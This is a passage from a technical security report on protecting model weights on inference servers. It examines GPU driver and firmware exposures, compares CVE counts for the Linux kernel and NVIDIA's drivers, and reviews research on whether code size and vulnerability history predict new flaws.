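- **Command queues.** The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP, but not their headers or a table of 129 memory addresses that locates the queues. The host can see when commands pass. By changing the stored read and write positions, it might also make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder them.
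- **Memory wiping.** The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory but doesn't encrypt them, so the host can watch them. The signal that reports completion has no protection, and the host could tamper with it.
- **Unified memory.** This feature gives the processor and GPU a common address space. Some of its queues for the SEC2 processor are unprotected, although signature checks may stop the GPU from running altered commands.

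Timing can leak information too. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP, logged over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took substantially longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so a host that measured the delays could learn something about how much data was moving.

These exposures reveal activity, and some might let the host interfere with it, but the researchers did not obtain the weights through any of them. The bulk data stayed encrypted on the paths they could inspect. They could not confirm this for CUDA's own transfers, which carry the weights, because that code is closed.

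## Counting recorded vulnerabilities per component

Public vulnerability records show where people have already found flaws, whereas code size and interface counts show only where flaws could be. The records are free and easy to search, but the count for a component is an imperfect measure of its risk because it can rise sharply when the code has hardly grown. In 2026, the counts for both the Linux kernel and NVIDIA's GPU driver rose several-fold within months. Linux's code had hardly grown, and NVIDIA's driver would have had to become many times larger to explain the rise.

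### How a flaw gets its number

1. A researcher, a customer or the maker's own staff find a flaw, and the maker confirms it.
2. The CNA responsible for the product reserves a CVE number.
3. The CNA publishes a record that names the affected products, platforms and versions, usually with a CVSS score. The maker normally releases a fix at about the same time.
4. Other organisations build on the record. Linux distributions issue their own notices, security firms write checks for their scanners, and websites add up the totals.

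An entry in the public database GCVE (2025) lists NVIDIA as the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for a flaw in its own Windows installer. Within three days, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added its assessment that there was no sign of exploitation.

The year in a CVE number can be misleading because it may differ from the year of publication. All five CVEs in NVIDIA's January 2026 driver bulletin, for example, have numbers that begin with 2025. Advisories can also outnumber flaws. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists at least five Amazon Linux advisories for that one driver update, each for a different package.

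### Assigning a flaw to a component

The affected-products field is the best guide to which component a flaw belongs to. MITRE's *CVE 2026 24197* lists "Tesla", NVIDIA's label for its data-centre GPUs, on three branches of the Linux driver. It also lists the Virtual GPU Manager, host software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. A server that gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, or runs on bare metal, doesn't need that manager, so flaws found only in the manager aren't included in that server's count.

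NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin shows how much sorting affects the count. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) describes 15 flaws individually, although TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported 14. Tenable's *NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver (May 2026)* (2026), a vulnerability-scanner check, lists 12 of the 15 for Linux.

| Flaws in the May 2026 bulletin | Number |
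|---|---|
| All | 15 |
| Without the one that affects only Windows | 14 |
| Without the two that affect only the Virtual GPU Manager | 12 |
| Of those, able to disclose any information | 6 |
| Of those, rated high for loss of confidentiality | 5 |

The other six Linux flaws let an attacker crash the machine, hang it or tamper with data, according to Cybersecurity Help's ratings. Therefore, only five or six of the bulletin's 15 flaws are relevant to keeping the weights secret. The five serious ones all require the attacker to be running a program on the machine already.

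The count of 12 Linux flaws is an upper limit for any particular GPU. Data-centre and desktop cards share most of the Linux driver, and OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, lists Tesla cards among the affected products. But an H100 owner would have to check the product field of each record to confirm that all 12 apply.

Component totals can also overlap. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) includes CVE-2026-24197, which is already on the Linux driver list, so adding the two lists counts it twice.

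Second-hand assignments of flaws to components can be wrong. Tenable's *NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver (January 2026)* (2026) assigns two of January's five flaws to the Linux driver. Its text describes one as a problem with loading DLLs (Windows library files) and the other as a flaw in G-Assist, NVIDIA's assistant for gaming PCs. Neither description fits a Linux server driver, so either the text or the assignment is mistaken. Vulners lists fixed Linux versions for the January bulletin, so at least one of the five flaws presumably affected Linux.

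### What Linux and NVIDIA choose to number

The Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024 and began issuing about ten times as many CVEs as other organisations had previously reported for the kernel. Its developers believe that almost any kernel bug could be a security problem for somebody, and that they cannot know how each user has set up a machine. They therefore assign a CVE to almost every fix with a possible security effect once it reaches a stable release.

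Some CVE entries have little to do with security. Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, describes entries from July 2026 that include a false warning when a virtual machine shuts down and wrong readings from a processor's performance counters, neither of which involves memory corruption.

NVIDIA assigns CVE numbers to the flaws it chooses to disclose, including some that its own staff find. It says its staff analyse and validate each reported concern before correcting it, and it credits outside finders by CVE number. In August 2026 it published three flaws in its network operating systems that its staff had found, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026).

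Outsiders can't tell how many flaws NVIDIA fixes without a CVE number. The firmware is closed, and NVIDIA publishes the open driver's source as one large update per release, so individual fixes are hard to pick out. Linux developers publish each fix separately, so anyone can check the code change for a given CVE.

A Linux total therefore includes many flaws that are useless to attackers, while an NVIDIA total may omit some useful ones, so a higher count for Linux is not evidence that Linux is less secure.

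### The Linux series

In the summer of 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, the senior kernel developer whose size estimates appeared earlier, posted a graph of CVEs per kernel release. News sites read slightly different numbers from it:

| Release | TechSpot (2026) | Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 to 6.19 | About 500 each | About 500 each |
| 7.0 | About 1,000 | About 1,200 |
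| 7.2 | Over 1,500 | Nearly 2,000 |

The difference for 7.2 may be due to timing. *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) reports that the number reached 1,500 with version 7.2 and was approaching 2,000 by 1 September.

The graph groups CVEs by the release in which developers fixed them, rather than the one in which the flaws entered the kernel, as a commenter pointed out below it. Kroah-Hartman, who posts as gregkh, replied that 5.15, released in 2021, introduced the most. The jump at 7.0 therefore doesn't mean that 7.0 introduced more flaws than its predecessors.

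He put the rise down to tools that "got a bit better in finding bugs". TechSpot credits AI code review and large language models with finding most of the flaws in recent releases. It adds that reports to the kernel's maintainers grew from two or three a week to between five and ten a day over two years, at least a twelvefold increase and much steeper than the rise in CVEs.

Many of the new entries concern old drivers that hardly anyone uses. Maintainers have responded by deleting some of this code, including the whole subsystem for ISDN, a digital telephone standard from the 1980s. The deletions reduce the line count and the number of future CVEs, but they don't make an inference server more secure if it never loaded those drivers.

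Monthly totals are less reliable than totals per release. Brad Spengler, who develops security patches for the kernel, counted 177 CVEs in March 2026, 378 in April and 892 in May. Spengler (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs hit a record pace in May*, notes that three earlier months had higher totals: 1,073 in May 2024, 905 in February 2025 and 1,051 in December 2025. In those months the kernel team was also assigning CVE numbers to old fixes. The 83% fall from December 2025 to March 2026 came largely from a drop in that backlog work.

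### NVIDIA's driver bulletins

| Bulletin | All CVEs | Affecting the Linux driver |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Not available | 6 |
| October 2025 | 6 | Not separated |
| January 2026 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| May 2026 | 14 or 15 | 12 |
| September 2026 | 114 | Not separated; at most 98 |

The 2025 figures come from Vulners' *NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver (July 2025)* (2025) and an unofficial copy of NVIDIA's October notice, *Security Bulletin* (2025). October's total was close to January's, but the Linux driver alone had six flaws in July 2025 and one or two in January, so January is a low starting point for Linux. May's 12 is only double the July figure.

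Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) divides the September total into 98 flaws in the GPU driver and 16 in the virtual GPU software. NVIDIA rates 63 of the driver flaws high and 35 medium. They include reads and writes outside the proper memory area, use of memory after the driver has released it, and access control failures. The only critical flaw, with a CVSS score of 9.9, is in the Linux version of the Virtual GPU Manager, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). Operators who don't share an inference server's GPUs between virtual machines can disregard that flaw.

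Neither site separates Linux flaws from Windows flaws. The two earlier bulletins of 2026 are a poor guide to the Linux share, because Linux accounted for one or two of the five flaws in January but 12 of the 13 driver flaws in May. Applying those proportions to September's 98 flaws gives anywhere from about 20 to 90 for Linux.

It is also unclear how many of the 98 CVEs apply to a current data-centre GPU. HardverFokusz.hu describes the update as being for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, all older than the H100, while Security NEXT describes a bulletin for the driver in general and says that the relevant flaws depend on the user's set-up. An owner can settle both points by downloading the 98 records and keeping those that list Tesla under a Linux platform.

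HardverFokusz.hu does not explain why the September update was so large. The most likely cause is that NVIDIA or outside researchers used AI to help search for flaws, as has happened with Linux. NVIDIA might also have started to disclose more of the flaws its own staff find, or held flaws back for one large release. The evidence for each of these explanations is indirect.

The increase extends beyond the driver. stack.watch, a site that compiles data from the US National Vulnerability Database, lists 418 CVEs across all NVIDIA products in 2026 up to mid-November, against 174 in 2025 and 34 in 2024. The average CVSS score rose from 6.7 in 2025 to 7.3 in 2026, so trivial entries can't explain the whole increase, though the scores largely reflect NVIDIA's own ratings.

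### Vulnerability density

Vulnerability density is the number of recorded vulnerabilities in a component divided by its size:

*D* = *V* / *S*

Here *V* is the number of CVEs over a stated period and *S* is the size in millions of lines.

The calculation below uses cloc's counts of Linux code lines, excluding comments and blank lines. There is no matching count for 6.19, so its size is estimated by assuming that the kernel grew at the same rate before 7.0 as after it.

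| Release | CVEs fixed | Lines of code | CVEs per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.19 | About 500 | About 29.2 million | 17 |
| 7.0 | About 1,000 | 29.6 million | 34 |
| 7.2 | 1,500 to 2,000 | 30.5 million | 49 to 66 |

CVE density roughly tripled or quadrupled while the code grew by about 4%. If the number of CVEs had grown only as fast as the code, Linux 7.2 would have had about 522, so code growth accounts for about 22 of the 1,000 or more additional CVEs. Most of the rest must come from people finding and reporting more flaws, since a few months of new code could hardly have raised the average that much.

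The age of individual flaws supports this. Of the nine that Alsawaf singled out as the most important in July 2026, one entered the kernel in version 3.1 (2011) and another in version 3.19 (2015). Both were already present in Linux 6.19, when the measured density was a third as high.

Density also falls when someone adds lines that contain no logic. About 560,000 lines entered the kernel between versions 7.2 and 7.3, according to *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version*, many of them AMD register definitions. They would lower the density by more than 1% without making anything safer. (The same article gives that one set of definitions 6.52 million lines, which can't be right for an addition of 560,000. The figure is close to the size of AMD's entire driver directory.)

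NVIDIA's density depends on rougher numbers. With 935,000 lines for the open kernel modules, headers included, it comes to:

| Bulletin | Linux driver CVEs | CVEs per million lines |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 2 |
| May 2026 | 12 | 13 |
| September 2026 | 20 to 90 | 21 to 96 |

Driver flaws on all platforms rose from 13 in May to 98 in September. There isn't a line count for each of these driver versions, but the code cannot have grown enough to explain the increase. A driver of 935,000 lines would have had to grow to about 7 million in four months to keep the number of flaws per line constant.

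The September figures probably overstate the density of flaws in the open modules because, according to Security NEXT, some of the 98 flaws are in firmware. If the bulletin covers GSP firmware, the line count should include it too, and adding the earlier estimate of 1.2 million lines would cut each density by more than half.

The difference between the two tables mostly reflects how Linux and NVIDIA assign CVEs. NVIDIA's January and May bulletins together come to about 15 CVEs per million lines, while Linux 7.2 alone has at least 49, but Linux assigns CVEs to false warnings and NVIDIA apparently doesn't. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, observed that the kernel has 200 times as much code as curl but not 200 times as many CVEs. The kernel therefore has fewer CVEs per line, but few people would take that as proof that it is safer than curl.

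For an inference server, the whole-kernel density is useful mainly as a rough check on workload. A server uses about 1.5 million lines of the kernel, so at 49 to 66 CVEs per million lines, 75 to 100 of the CVEs fixed in Linux 7.2 would be in code it uses. The true number could be lower, since many of the new entries concern obsolete drivers. It could also be higher, because Kurmus and colleagues found past vulnerabilities more common in code that an ordinary program can reach.

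A distribution's security notices can list vulnerabilities that don't affect the owner's server, so the owner has to sort them. OSV's *USN-8508-1* (2026) lists 84 CVEs for one July update to Ubuntu's kernel for NVIDIA systems. Ubuntu's *USN-8508-1* (2026) includes S390 among the subsystems it names, but S390 is the architecture of IBM mainframes, and no NVIDIA server uses it.

### Sorting 481 kernel CVEs for $192

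Alsawaf, who works on the kernel team at the Linux distributor CIQ, published a triage on 23 July 2026 of all 481 kernel CVEs that had appeared so far that month. Anthropic's Claude models did the analysis in stages and dismissed CVEs at the cheapest stage that could rule them out.

| Stage | CVEs examined | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the published description and other metadata | 481 | 214 |
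| Read the code change that fixed the flaw | 267 | 204 |
| Study the source to see whether an attacker could use the flaw | 63 | 36 |
| Try to refute each remaining finding, then rank the results | 27 | 18 |
| Reported as important | 9 | |

The triage cost about $192, or 40 cents per CVE. At July's pace, triaging a year of kernel CVEs would cost about $3,000, far less than an inference server. These figures leave out some later work, including checking whether an attacker could combine several flaws.

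Alsawaf concluded that none of the 481 called for an emergency update on machines in general. He reported four serious flaws and five others that matter only where the owner has turned on a particular service or build option. The four serious ones are:

- A flaw in the driver for an older Intel network card could let an attacker on the same local network run code in the kernel. It requires an uncommon switching mode.
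- A debugging function for AMD's encrypted virtual machines could let a program on the host gain full control of the host.
- A flaw in the host's support for SEV-SNP could let a hostile guest take over the host.
- A flaw in shared code for network file systems could let a malicious file server run code on a machine that reads from it.

The importance of these flaws changes when the aim is to protect a model's weights. The SEV-SNP flaw is urgent for a cloud provider but less of a threat to a customer whose weights are in a separate confidential VM, because confidential computing is already designed for a hostile host.

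Storage is normally outside the trusted computing base. But if a server reads the encrypted weight file over one of the affected file systems, a hostile storage provider could use the file-system flaw to attack the kernel that later holds the decrypted weights. The fix is therefore urgent for inference servers that load their models this way.

The dismissals need the same scrutiny. At least 26 of the dismissed entries concern AMD's GPU driver, and at least 23 of those were dismissed partly because the machine must have the device. That reason is sensible for a general audience, since most Linux servers have no AMD GPU, but an AMD inference server always has one. Most of these entries also list "local access" as a condition, which any program or container with permission to use the GPU meets.

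Because the earlier stages could dismiss a CVE on these grounds, many of the 26 may not have reached the stage for assessing whether an attacker could use them. More than half concern the GPU's video and image engines, which are of little use for running a language model. An owner could start with the three in AMDKFD, AMD's compute driver, and a fourth that affects ROCm workloads. They may be harmless, but the triage doesn't establish that for a machine with the hardware.

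Another common reason for dismissal is that developers have already fixed the flaw. That protects only owners who have installed the fix.

An NVIDIA server doesn't load AMD's driver, so those dismissals are correct there. But NVIDIA's driver is outside the Linux source tree, and the 481 don't include its flaws. The owner would have to triage NVIDIA's bulletins separately, with less source code available.

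Jan Schaumann, whose message Alsawaf was answering, had raised the fair objection that a language model sorting flaws hasn't helped much if it picks a dozen one day and another 25 the next. Alsawaf partly agrees. His later stages overturned two findings that earlier ones had rated as routes to higher privilege, and corrected the reasoning on a third. He doesn't report repeating the whole process, which would test Schaumann's objection directly and cost another $192.

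### Firmware, the BMC and serving software

Counts for the other layers come mainly from websites that group CVEs by product name. vuln.today gave these totals for NVIDIA's products in July 2026:

| Product | CVEs |
|---|---|
| DGX A100 firmware | 19 |
| DGX H100 firmware | 15 |
| BMC firmware | 9 |
| DGX OS, NVIDIA's version of Linux for its servers | 14 |
| Triton Inference Server | 40 |
| TensorRT-LLM | 12 |

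DGX is NVIDIA's line of complete AI servers. The higher total for the A100 model doesn't show that its firmware is worse, since it has been on sale longer and people have had more time to examine it. The BMC and DGX totals may overlap, because a DGX firmware package can include the BMC's software. Both exclude BMC software from other makers, so owners of other brands of server have to look up their maker's record.

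Neither vuln.today nor stack.watch has a separate entry for GSP firmware. NVIDIA ships the firmware with the driver and can report flaws in both in the same bulletin, so a search for the firmware by name may find no vulnerabilities, even though it is equivalent to about a million lines of code.

Product labels are unreliable in other ways. stack.watch has separate totals for "Gpu Display Driver" (78), "Gpu Driver" (7), "Geforce" (124) and "Tesla" (123), although one flaw in the shared driver can affect all of them. Its product table omits TensorRT-LLM, but its list of recent flaws includes three in that program from a single day in October. The site warns that it may file a flaw under a different name, so its total of one for NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU, could easily be an undercount.

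Serving software deserves more attention than its vulnerability totals suggest. Triton and TensorRT-LLM are NVIDIA programs for running models, so they hold the decrypted weights, and remote users can often send them requests directly. One Triton flaw listed by vuln.today, with a CVSS score of 9.8, lets a remote attacker bypass authentication without an account. By November, stack.watch had listed 65 vulnerabilities in Triton.

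OSG ranked the May bulletins differently. It warned its members about flaws in the GPU driver, Triton and TensorRT-LLM, and judged those in the Linux GPU driver the most relevant. This ranking makes sense where many researchers run their own programs on shared machines. A company that runs one model for the public and doesn't let outsiders start programs would probably rank Triton first.

Management software that runs outside the server can also belong in the trusted computing base. In September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in its Infrastructure Controller, which automates the management of bare-metal servers. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) describes the worst as a password or similar credential written into the program, with a CVSS score of 9.8. Such a controller meets the inclusion test if it can reinstall a server's operating system or firmware.

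### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, the security firm VulnCheck estimated in November 2026, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. By then, the number of flaws recorded that year across all software had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total.

The share of flaws that were exploited stayed close to 1.4% even though the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. If the additional flaws had all been harmless, the share would have roughly halved. At least some of the flaws the new tools find are therefore useful to attackers.

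Applying the 1.4% rate to the counts above gives one or two of September's 98 NVIDIA driver flaws and 21 to 28 of the CVEs fixed in Linux 7.2. These are rough estimates because the rate is an average over all kinds of software, including web applications that anyone on the internet can attack. A driver flaw that requires a program already running on the machine is useful to fewer attackers, but an attacker who wants one company's weights may put effort into a flaw that ordinary criminals would ignore.

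CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have used. vuln.today summarised 94 NVIDIA-related flaws and found none in the catalogue, though two had public code demonstrating an attack. At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, we would expect about 1.3 exploited flaws among 94 and a 27% chance of none, so the result is weak evidence that NVIDIA's products are safer than average. The catalogue also covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and the theft of a model's weights can go unnoticed because the model keeps working normally.

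## Whether size and past vulnerabilities predict new ones

A component's size and CVE count are useful for planning only if they help predict undiscovered flaws. Researchers have tested such measures since at least 2001, mainly on Linux, Windows and the Firefox web browser. Larger pieces of software generally have more flaws, and the largest and most frequently edited ones are good places to start looking. But the prediction models either missed most of the vulnerable files or wrongly flagged a great many clean ones. The studies did not cover GSP firmware or NVIDIA's Linux driver, so applying their results to an inference server takes some guesswork.

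### Faults in the Linux kernel

Comparing parts of a kernel fairly requires searching them equally hard. Chou, Yang and colleagues did this in *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001) by adding twelve automatic checkers to a compiler and running them over the whole kernel. The checkers looked for simple mistakes, such as using memory after freeing it or failing to release a lock. They found about 1,000 distinct errors in 21 versions of Linux spanning seven years.

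For each checker, the team also counted the places where a programmer could have made the mistake, which they called notes:

error rate = errors / notes

If a kernel has ten such places and one error, its error rate for that checker is 10%. Three kinds of code had high rates:

- Drivers had rates up to three to seven times those in the rest of the kernel, depending on the type of error.
- The largest quarter of functions had two to six times the rate of the smallest quarter.
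- The newest quarter of files had up to twice the rate of the oldest quarter.

Chou and colleagues suggested that driver programmers often know the device better than they know the kernel, and that drivers get less testing because few sites have a given device. Light testing is less likely to be a problem for a data-centre GPU driver, because many companies run it all day.

A decade later, drivers no longer had an unusually high fault rate. For *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014), Palix, Thomas and colleagues rewrote most of the checkers because the originals were not public, then ran them on every release from 2.6.0 in 2003 to 3.0 in 2011.

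| From Linux 2.6.0 to 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +160% |
| Faults found | +12.5% |
| Faults per line | −57% |

A forecast of the kernel's faults based on its growth would have been badly wrong, partly because the share of notes (opportunities to make these mistakes) that ended in a fault kept falling. The number of notes per line of code stayed almost constant, and the total had a correlation of 0.998 with code size across releases, so lines of code were an excellent measure of these opportunities. Developers added faults at a growing rate, but in many releases they removed more than they added.

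From version 2.6.19 (2006), the fault rate in drivers was about average for the kernel, which Palix and colleagues attribute to the attention drivers get in review. File systems and processor-specific code had higher rates. More than 90% of the faults in the processor-specific code were outside the x86 part, so they would not affect a typical x86 server. Weighting driver lines three to seven times as heavily as other lines would have been reasonable for an estimate made in 2001, but wrong for one made in 2006.

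Most of these faults are not known vulnerabilities, although at least one fault of a type the checkers look for, in which code uses a pointer before checking whether it is valid, let an attacker gain full control of a machine. A 57% fall in simple coding mistakes does not mean exploitable flaws fell by the same amount.

### Correlation

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Spearman's version ranks the same items by each quantity and measures how well the two orders agree.

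In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (2010), Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams calculated Spearman correlation coefficients for Windows Vista, which had more than 40 million lines of code and 66 publicly recorded vulnerabilities by April 2009. They analyzed binaries, which are compiled program and library files, and counted a binary as vulnerable if Microsoft changed it in a security update after release.

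| Property of the binary | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Number of edits | 0.292 |
| Total lines of code | 0.281 |
| Total complexity | 0.276 |
| Engineers who had worked on it and left | 0.270 |
| Total lines changed since the last release | 0.254 |

Of the 30 properties with a significant correlation, line count was the second strongest. The researchers nevertheless describe all the effects as small.

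The coefficients make size look less useful than it may be. Most binaries had no recorded vulnerability, so they all tie for last place, and no ordering by size can match a list made up mostly of ties. Suppose a share *p* of binaries have one flaw each and the rest have none. Even a perfect predictor, which ranked every flawed binary above every clean one, would reach only

highest possible coefficient = √(3*p*(1 − *p*))

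If 3% of binaries were vulnerable, the highest possible correlation coefficient would be about 0.30. The limit for Vista is unknown because Zimmermann and colleagues say only that few of its binaries were vulnerable. But a coefficient of 0.281 doesn't prove that size hardly matters, since it could be close to the limit.

### Precision and recall

A reviewer needs to know which binaries to examine, and a correlation coefficient doesn't provide that. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained models to estimate the probability that each binary was vulnerable and flagged those with a probability of at least 50%. They trained each model on a random two-thirds of the binaries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. Two figures describe the result:

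precision = vulnerable binaries flagged / all binaries flagged

recall = vulnerable binaries flagged / all vulnerable binaries

A model based on how Microsoft had organised the work, such as how many engineers had edited a binary, had a median precision of 0.667 and a recall of slightly under 0.2. If 30 of 1,000 binaries were vulnerable, a model with about that performance would flag nine, and six of those would be vulnerable. A reviewer choosing binaries at random would be right only 3% of the time, so the nine flagged binaries would be a good place to start. But the other 24 vulnerable binaries would be among the 991 that the model did not flag.

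The same models ranked binaries well. The binary that a model placed first was vulnerable 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the type of model, as were 42% to 62% of the top ten. A model can rank well and still miss most flaws because the extreme cases, such as huge binaries that hundreds of engineers have edited, are easy to recognise but few. In the example, an unflagged binary has only a 2.4% chance of being vulnerable, but there are so many unflagged binaries that they include four-fifths of the vulnerable ones. Defenders with limited time therefore benefit from starting at the top of the list, but an attacker needs only one flaw, which could be in any binary.

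Another model used each binary's dependencies on other binaries instead of its size, and its median recall was 0.40 with a precision of 0.60. According to the researchers, dependencies indicate what a program does, and programs that connect to the internet, for example, share certain dependencies and are more likely to have vulnerabilities. How easily outsiders can reach a binary appears to matter too. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) found that the 48.4% of Windows 8 binaries that appeared in crash records contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities.

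For an inference server, this is a reason to examine the program that parses users' requests earlier than its line count alone would suggest.

### Finding more flaws by accepting false alarms

A model's designer can raise recall by flagging more files, but this lowers precision. Shin, Meneely and colleagues favored recall over precision in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011). They studied 34 releases of Firefox, as well as the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. The kernel had 13,568 C files and 258 known vulnerabilities. Their 28 measures covered complexity (including line counts), how much the code had changed, and the developers involved.

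Models that combined all three kinds of measure found more than 80% of the vulnerable files in both projects and wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the others. Precision was still below 5% because fewer than 1.4% of files were vulnerable, so these rates overstate any improvement on the Vista result. If the three percentages were exactly 80, 25 and 1.4, the Linux kernel would have about 190 vulnerable files, and a model would find about 150 of them but also flag more than 3,300 clean ones.

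Another problem with the models based on complexity was that they mostly flagged long files. In Firefox, they found 76% to 86% of the vulnerable files, but the flagged files contained 74% to 85% of all the code. Reviewers using these models would have read at most 7% fewer lines than if they had picked files at random until they had covered as many vulnerabilities. The saving in Linux was also 7%, compared with more than 28% for models based on the amount of change or on developer activity.

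Choosing complex files saves a reviewer only 7% of the reading, so vulnerabilities must be spread roughly in proportion to lines of code. This supports the premise that flaws grow with code, which the argument for a small trusted computing base depends on. The result applies within each project, where the same community wrote and reviewed all the code. It doesn't establish that a million lines from NVIDIA contain as many flaws as a million lines of Linux.

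In Linux, the number of developers who had changed a file was the only single measure that usually met the team's target of at least 70% recall with fewer than 25% false alarms. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a study of the same kernel by Meneely and Williams, in which files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability. An outsider can count developers for Linux but not for NVIDIA's driver, because its individual changes aren't public.

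### Predicting later flaws from earlier ones

Splitting the data at random makes prediction easier, because a model can train on flaws from 2010 and then be tested on flaws from 2008. In *Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2016), Jimenez, Papadakis and Le Traon avoided this by training models on earlier fixes and testing them on later ones, for each of 20 Linux kernel releases between 2008 and 2012. Their dataset contained 743 vulnerabilities affecting 1,640 files. In their most realistic test, about 3% of the files were vulnerable, as in Linux itself.

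| What the model used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, amount of change and number of developers | 39% | 24% |
| Header files included and functions called | 73% | 46% |
| Words in the source code | 93% | 27% |

Of the three models, the one that used complexity and change came closest to measuring size, and it had the lowest precision and recall. Even the model with the highest recall missed more than half of the vulnerable files.

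These figures are probably still too favourable. The researchers took their clean files from those never reported as vulnerable, but someone building a model in 2010 could not have known which files those would be, because some that looked clean then contained flaws that people found later. *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (Jimenez, Rwemalika and Papadakis, 2019) reports that models performed much worse when limited to the information available at the time of training.

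More recent studies found a similar weakness in newer methods. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) tested deep-learning detectors whose published scores reached 99%. The detectors did worse on whole codebases than on only the code that developers had changed to fix known flaws.

*Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) examines models that assess each code change as a developer submits it. Its data include more than a million changes to Linux and the video software FFmpeg. The usual, idealised test has about equal numbers of safe and vulnerable changes, whereas the history of Linux has 127 safe changes for every vulnerable one.

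The study scores the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of changes that are vulnerable, which is 0.008 for Linux. The average score on Linux fell from 0.805 in the idealised test to 0.016 in the realistic one. The best model scored 0.031, about four times the score for guessing. Two models that had led the idealised test scored 0.005, slightly worse than guessing, because they learned to classify nearly every change as safe. Standard methods for handling rare examples, such as repeating the vulnerable ones during training, did not solve the problem.

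These models use patterns in past flaws to estimate where new ones might be. The AI tools behind the 2026 rise in CVE counts instead report specific flaws, which a person can then confirm, so their success doesn't make size or history a better predictor.

### Does code get safer with age?

Old code might be safer because people have had more time to find its flaws. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. They tracked fifteen releases over seven and a half years and traced each reported vulnerability to the release that introduced it.

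By the end of the study, 61% of the lines in OpenBSD predated the first release studied and had not changed since. Vulnerabilities already present at the start made up 62% of those reported, so old code had roughly its proportional share of vulnerabilities. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over time, but slowly. Half of them went unreported for at least the first 2.6 years of the study.

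The results for Linux are less consistent. Chou and colleagues found higher error rates in new files. But Palix and colleagues split the files of one of the same kernel versions into finer age groups and found the lowest rate (0.57%) in files less than eight months old and the highest (about 0.9% or more) in files between eight and 26 months old. Perhaps the newest files had not yet accumulated hurried changes, but the age groups alone aren't enough to tell.

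A past flaw in a component is also weaker evidence of future flaws than it may seem. Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (2007) that Mozilla components with one past vulnerability were generally not likely to have another. Components that used similar libraries or functions to vulnerable ones were at greater risk. An owner who reads about a flaw in one model-file parser should therefore check the server's other parsers too.

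History may be more useful for predicting how quickly developers fix a flaw. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) found that CVSS scores had almost no association with the time to a fix in Linux, but newer kernels received fixes sooner. Running a recent kernel would therefore shorten the server's exposure to known flaws, although it wouldn't help predict where new ones will appear.

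### The case against past counts

Studies based on recorded vulnerabilities can include only those that somebody has found and reported, which distorts the counts in several ways.

Chou and colleagues point out that manual error reports overrepresent the places where skilled developers happened to look. Shin and colleagues had to treat a file as "neutral" if no vulnerability had yet been found in it. A model trained on such data partly reflects where people have searched. For example, if researchers examine large files more often, size will correlate more strongly with known vulnerabilities than with actual flaws.

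Linux and NVIDIA assign CVE numbers by different rules, so their totals can't be compared directly. CVE counts jumped in 2026 mostly because searches for vulnerabilities improved, so a forecast based on 2025 counts would have failed even if the code had stayed the same.

Researchers study projects that keep good records of their vulnerabilities. Jimenez and colleagues chose Linux partly because its vulnerability reports usually contain a link to the fix. They started with 1,050 reports and ended with 743 vulnerabilities they could match to files. Closed firmware can't be studied this way because outsiders can't see which code a fix changed.

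A component that nobody has examined will have no recorded vulnerabilities, however many it contains. An owner who compared GSP firmware with Linux by CVE count could easily favour the firmware just because fewer people have examined it.

### Adjusting for search effort

It is best to measure how many flaws people find for a given amount of effort. Suppose reviewers find 20 flaws in 1,000 hours of work on a GPU driver and 10 flaws in 100 hours on a BMC. The driver has twice as many recorded flaws, but reviewers found five times as many per hour in the BMC. The BMC is therefore the better place for the next hour of review, and probably the easier target for an attacker with similar skills.

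The trend in flaws found is also informative if search effort stays constant. If another 1,000 hours on the driver by equally skilled reviewers yields only five flaws, the easy ones are probably running out. The decline in reports that Ozment and Schechter observed is encouraging only if people were still searching OpenBSD's old code as hard as before.

Chou and colleagues' checkers provide this kind of adjustment because they check every file equally thoroughly. The team ran four of them on OpenBSD and found error rates 1.2 to six times higher than in Linux, despite OpenBSD's reputation for security.

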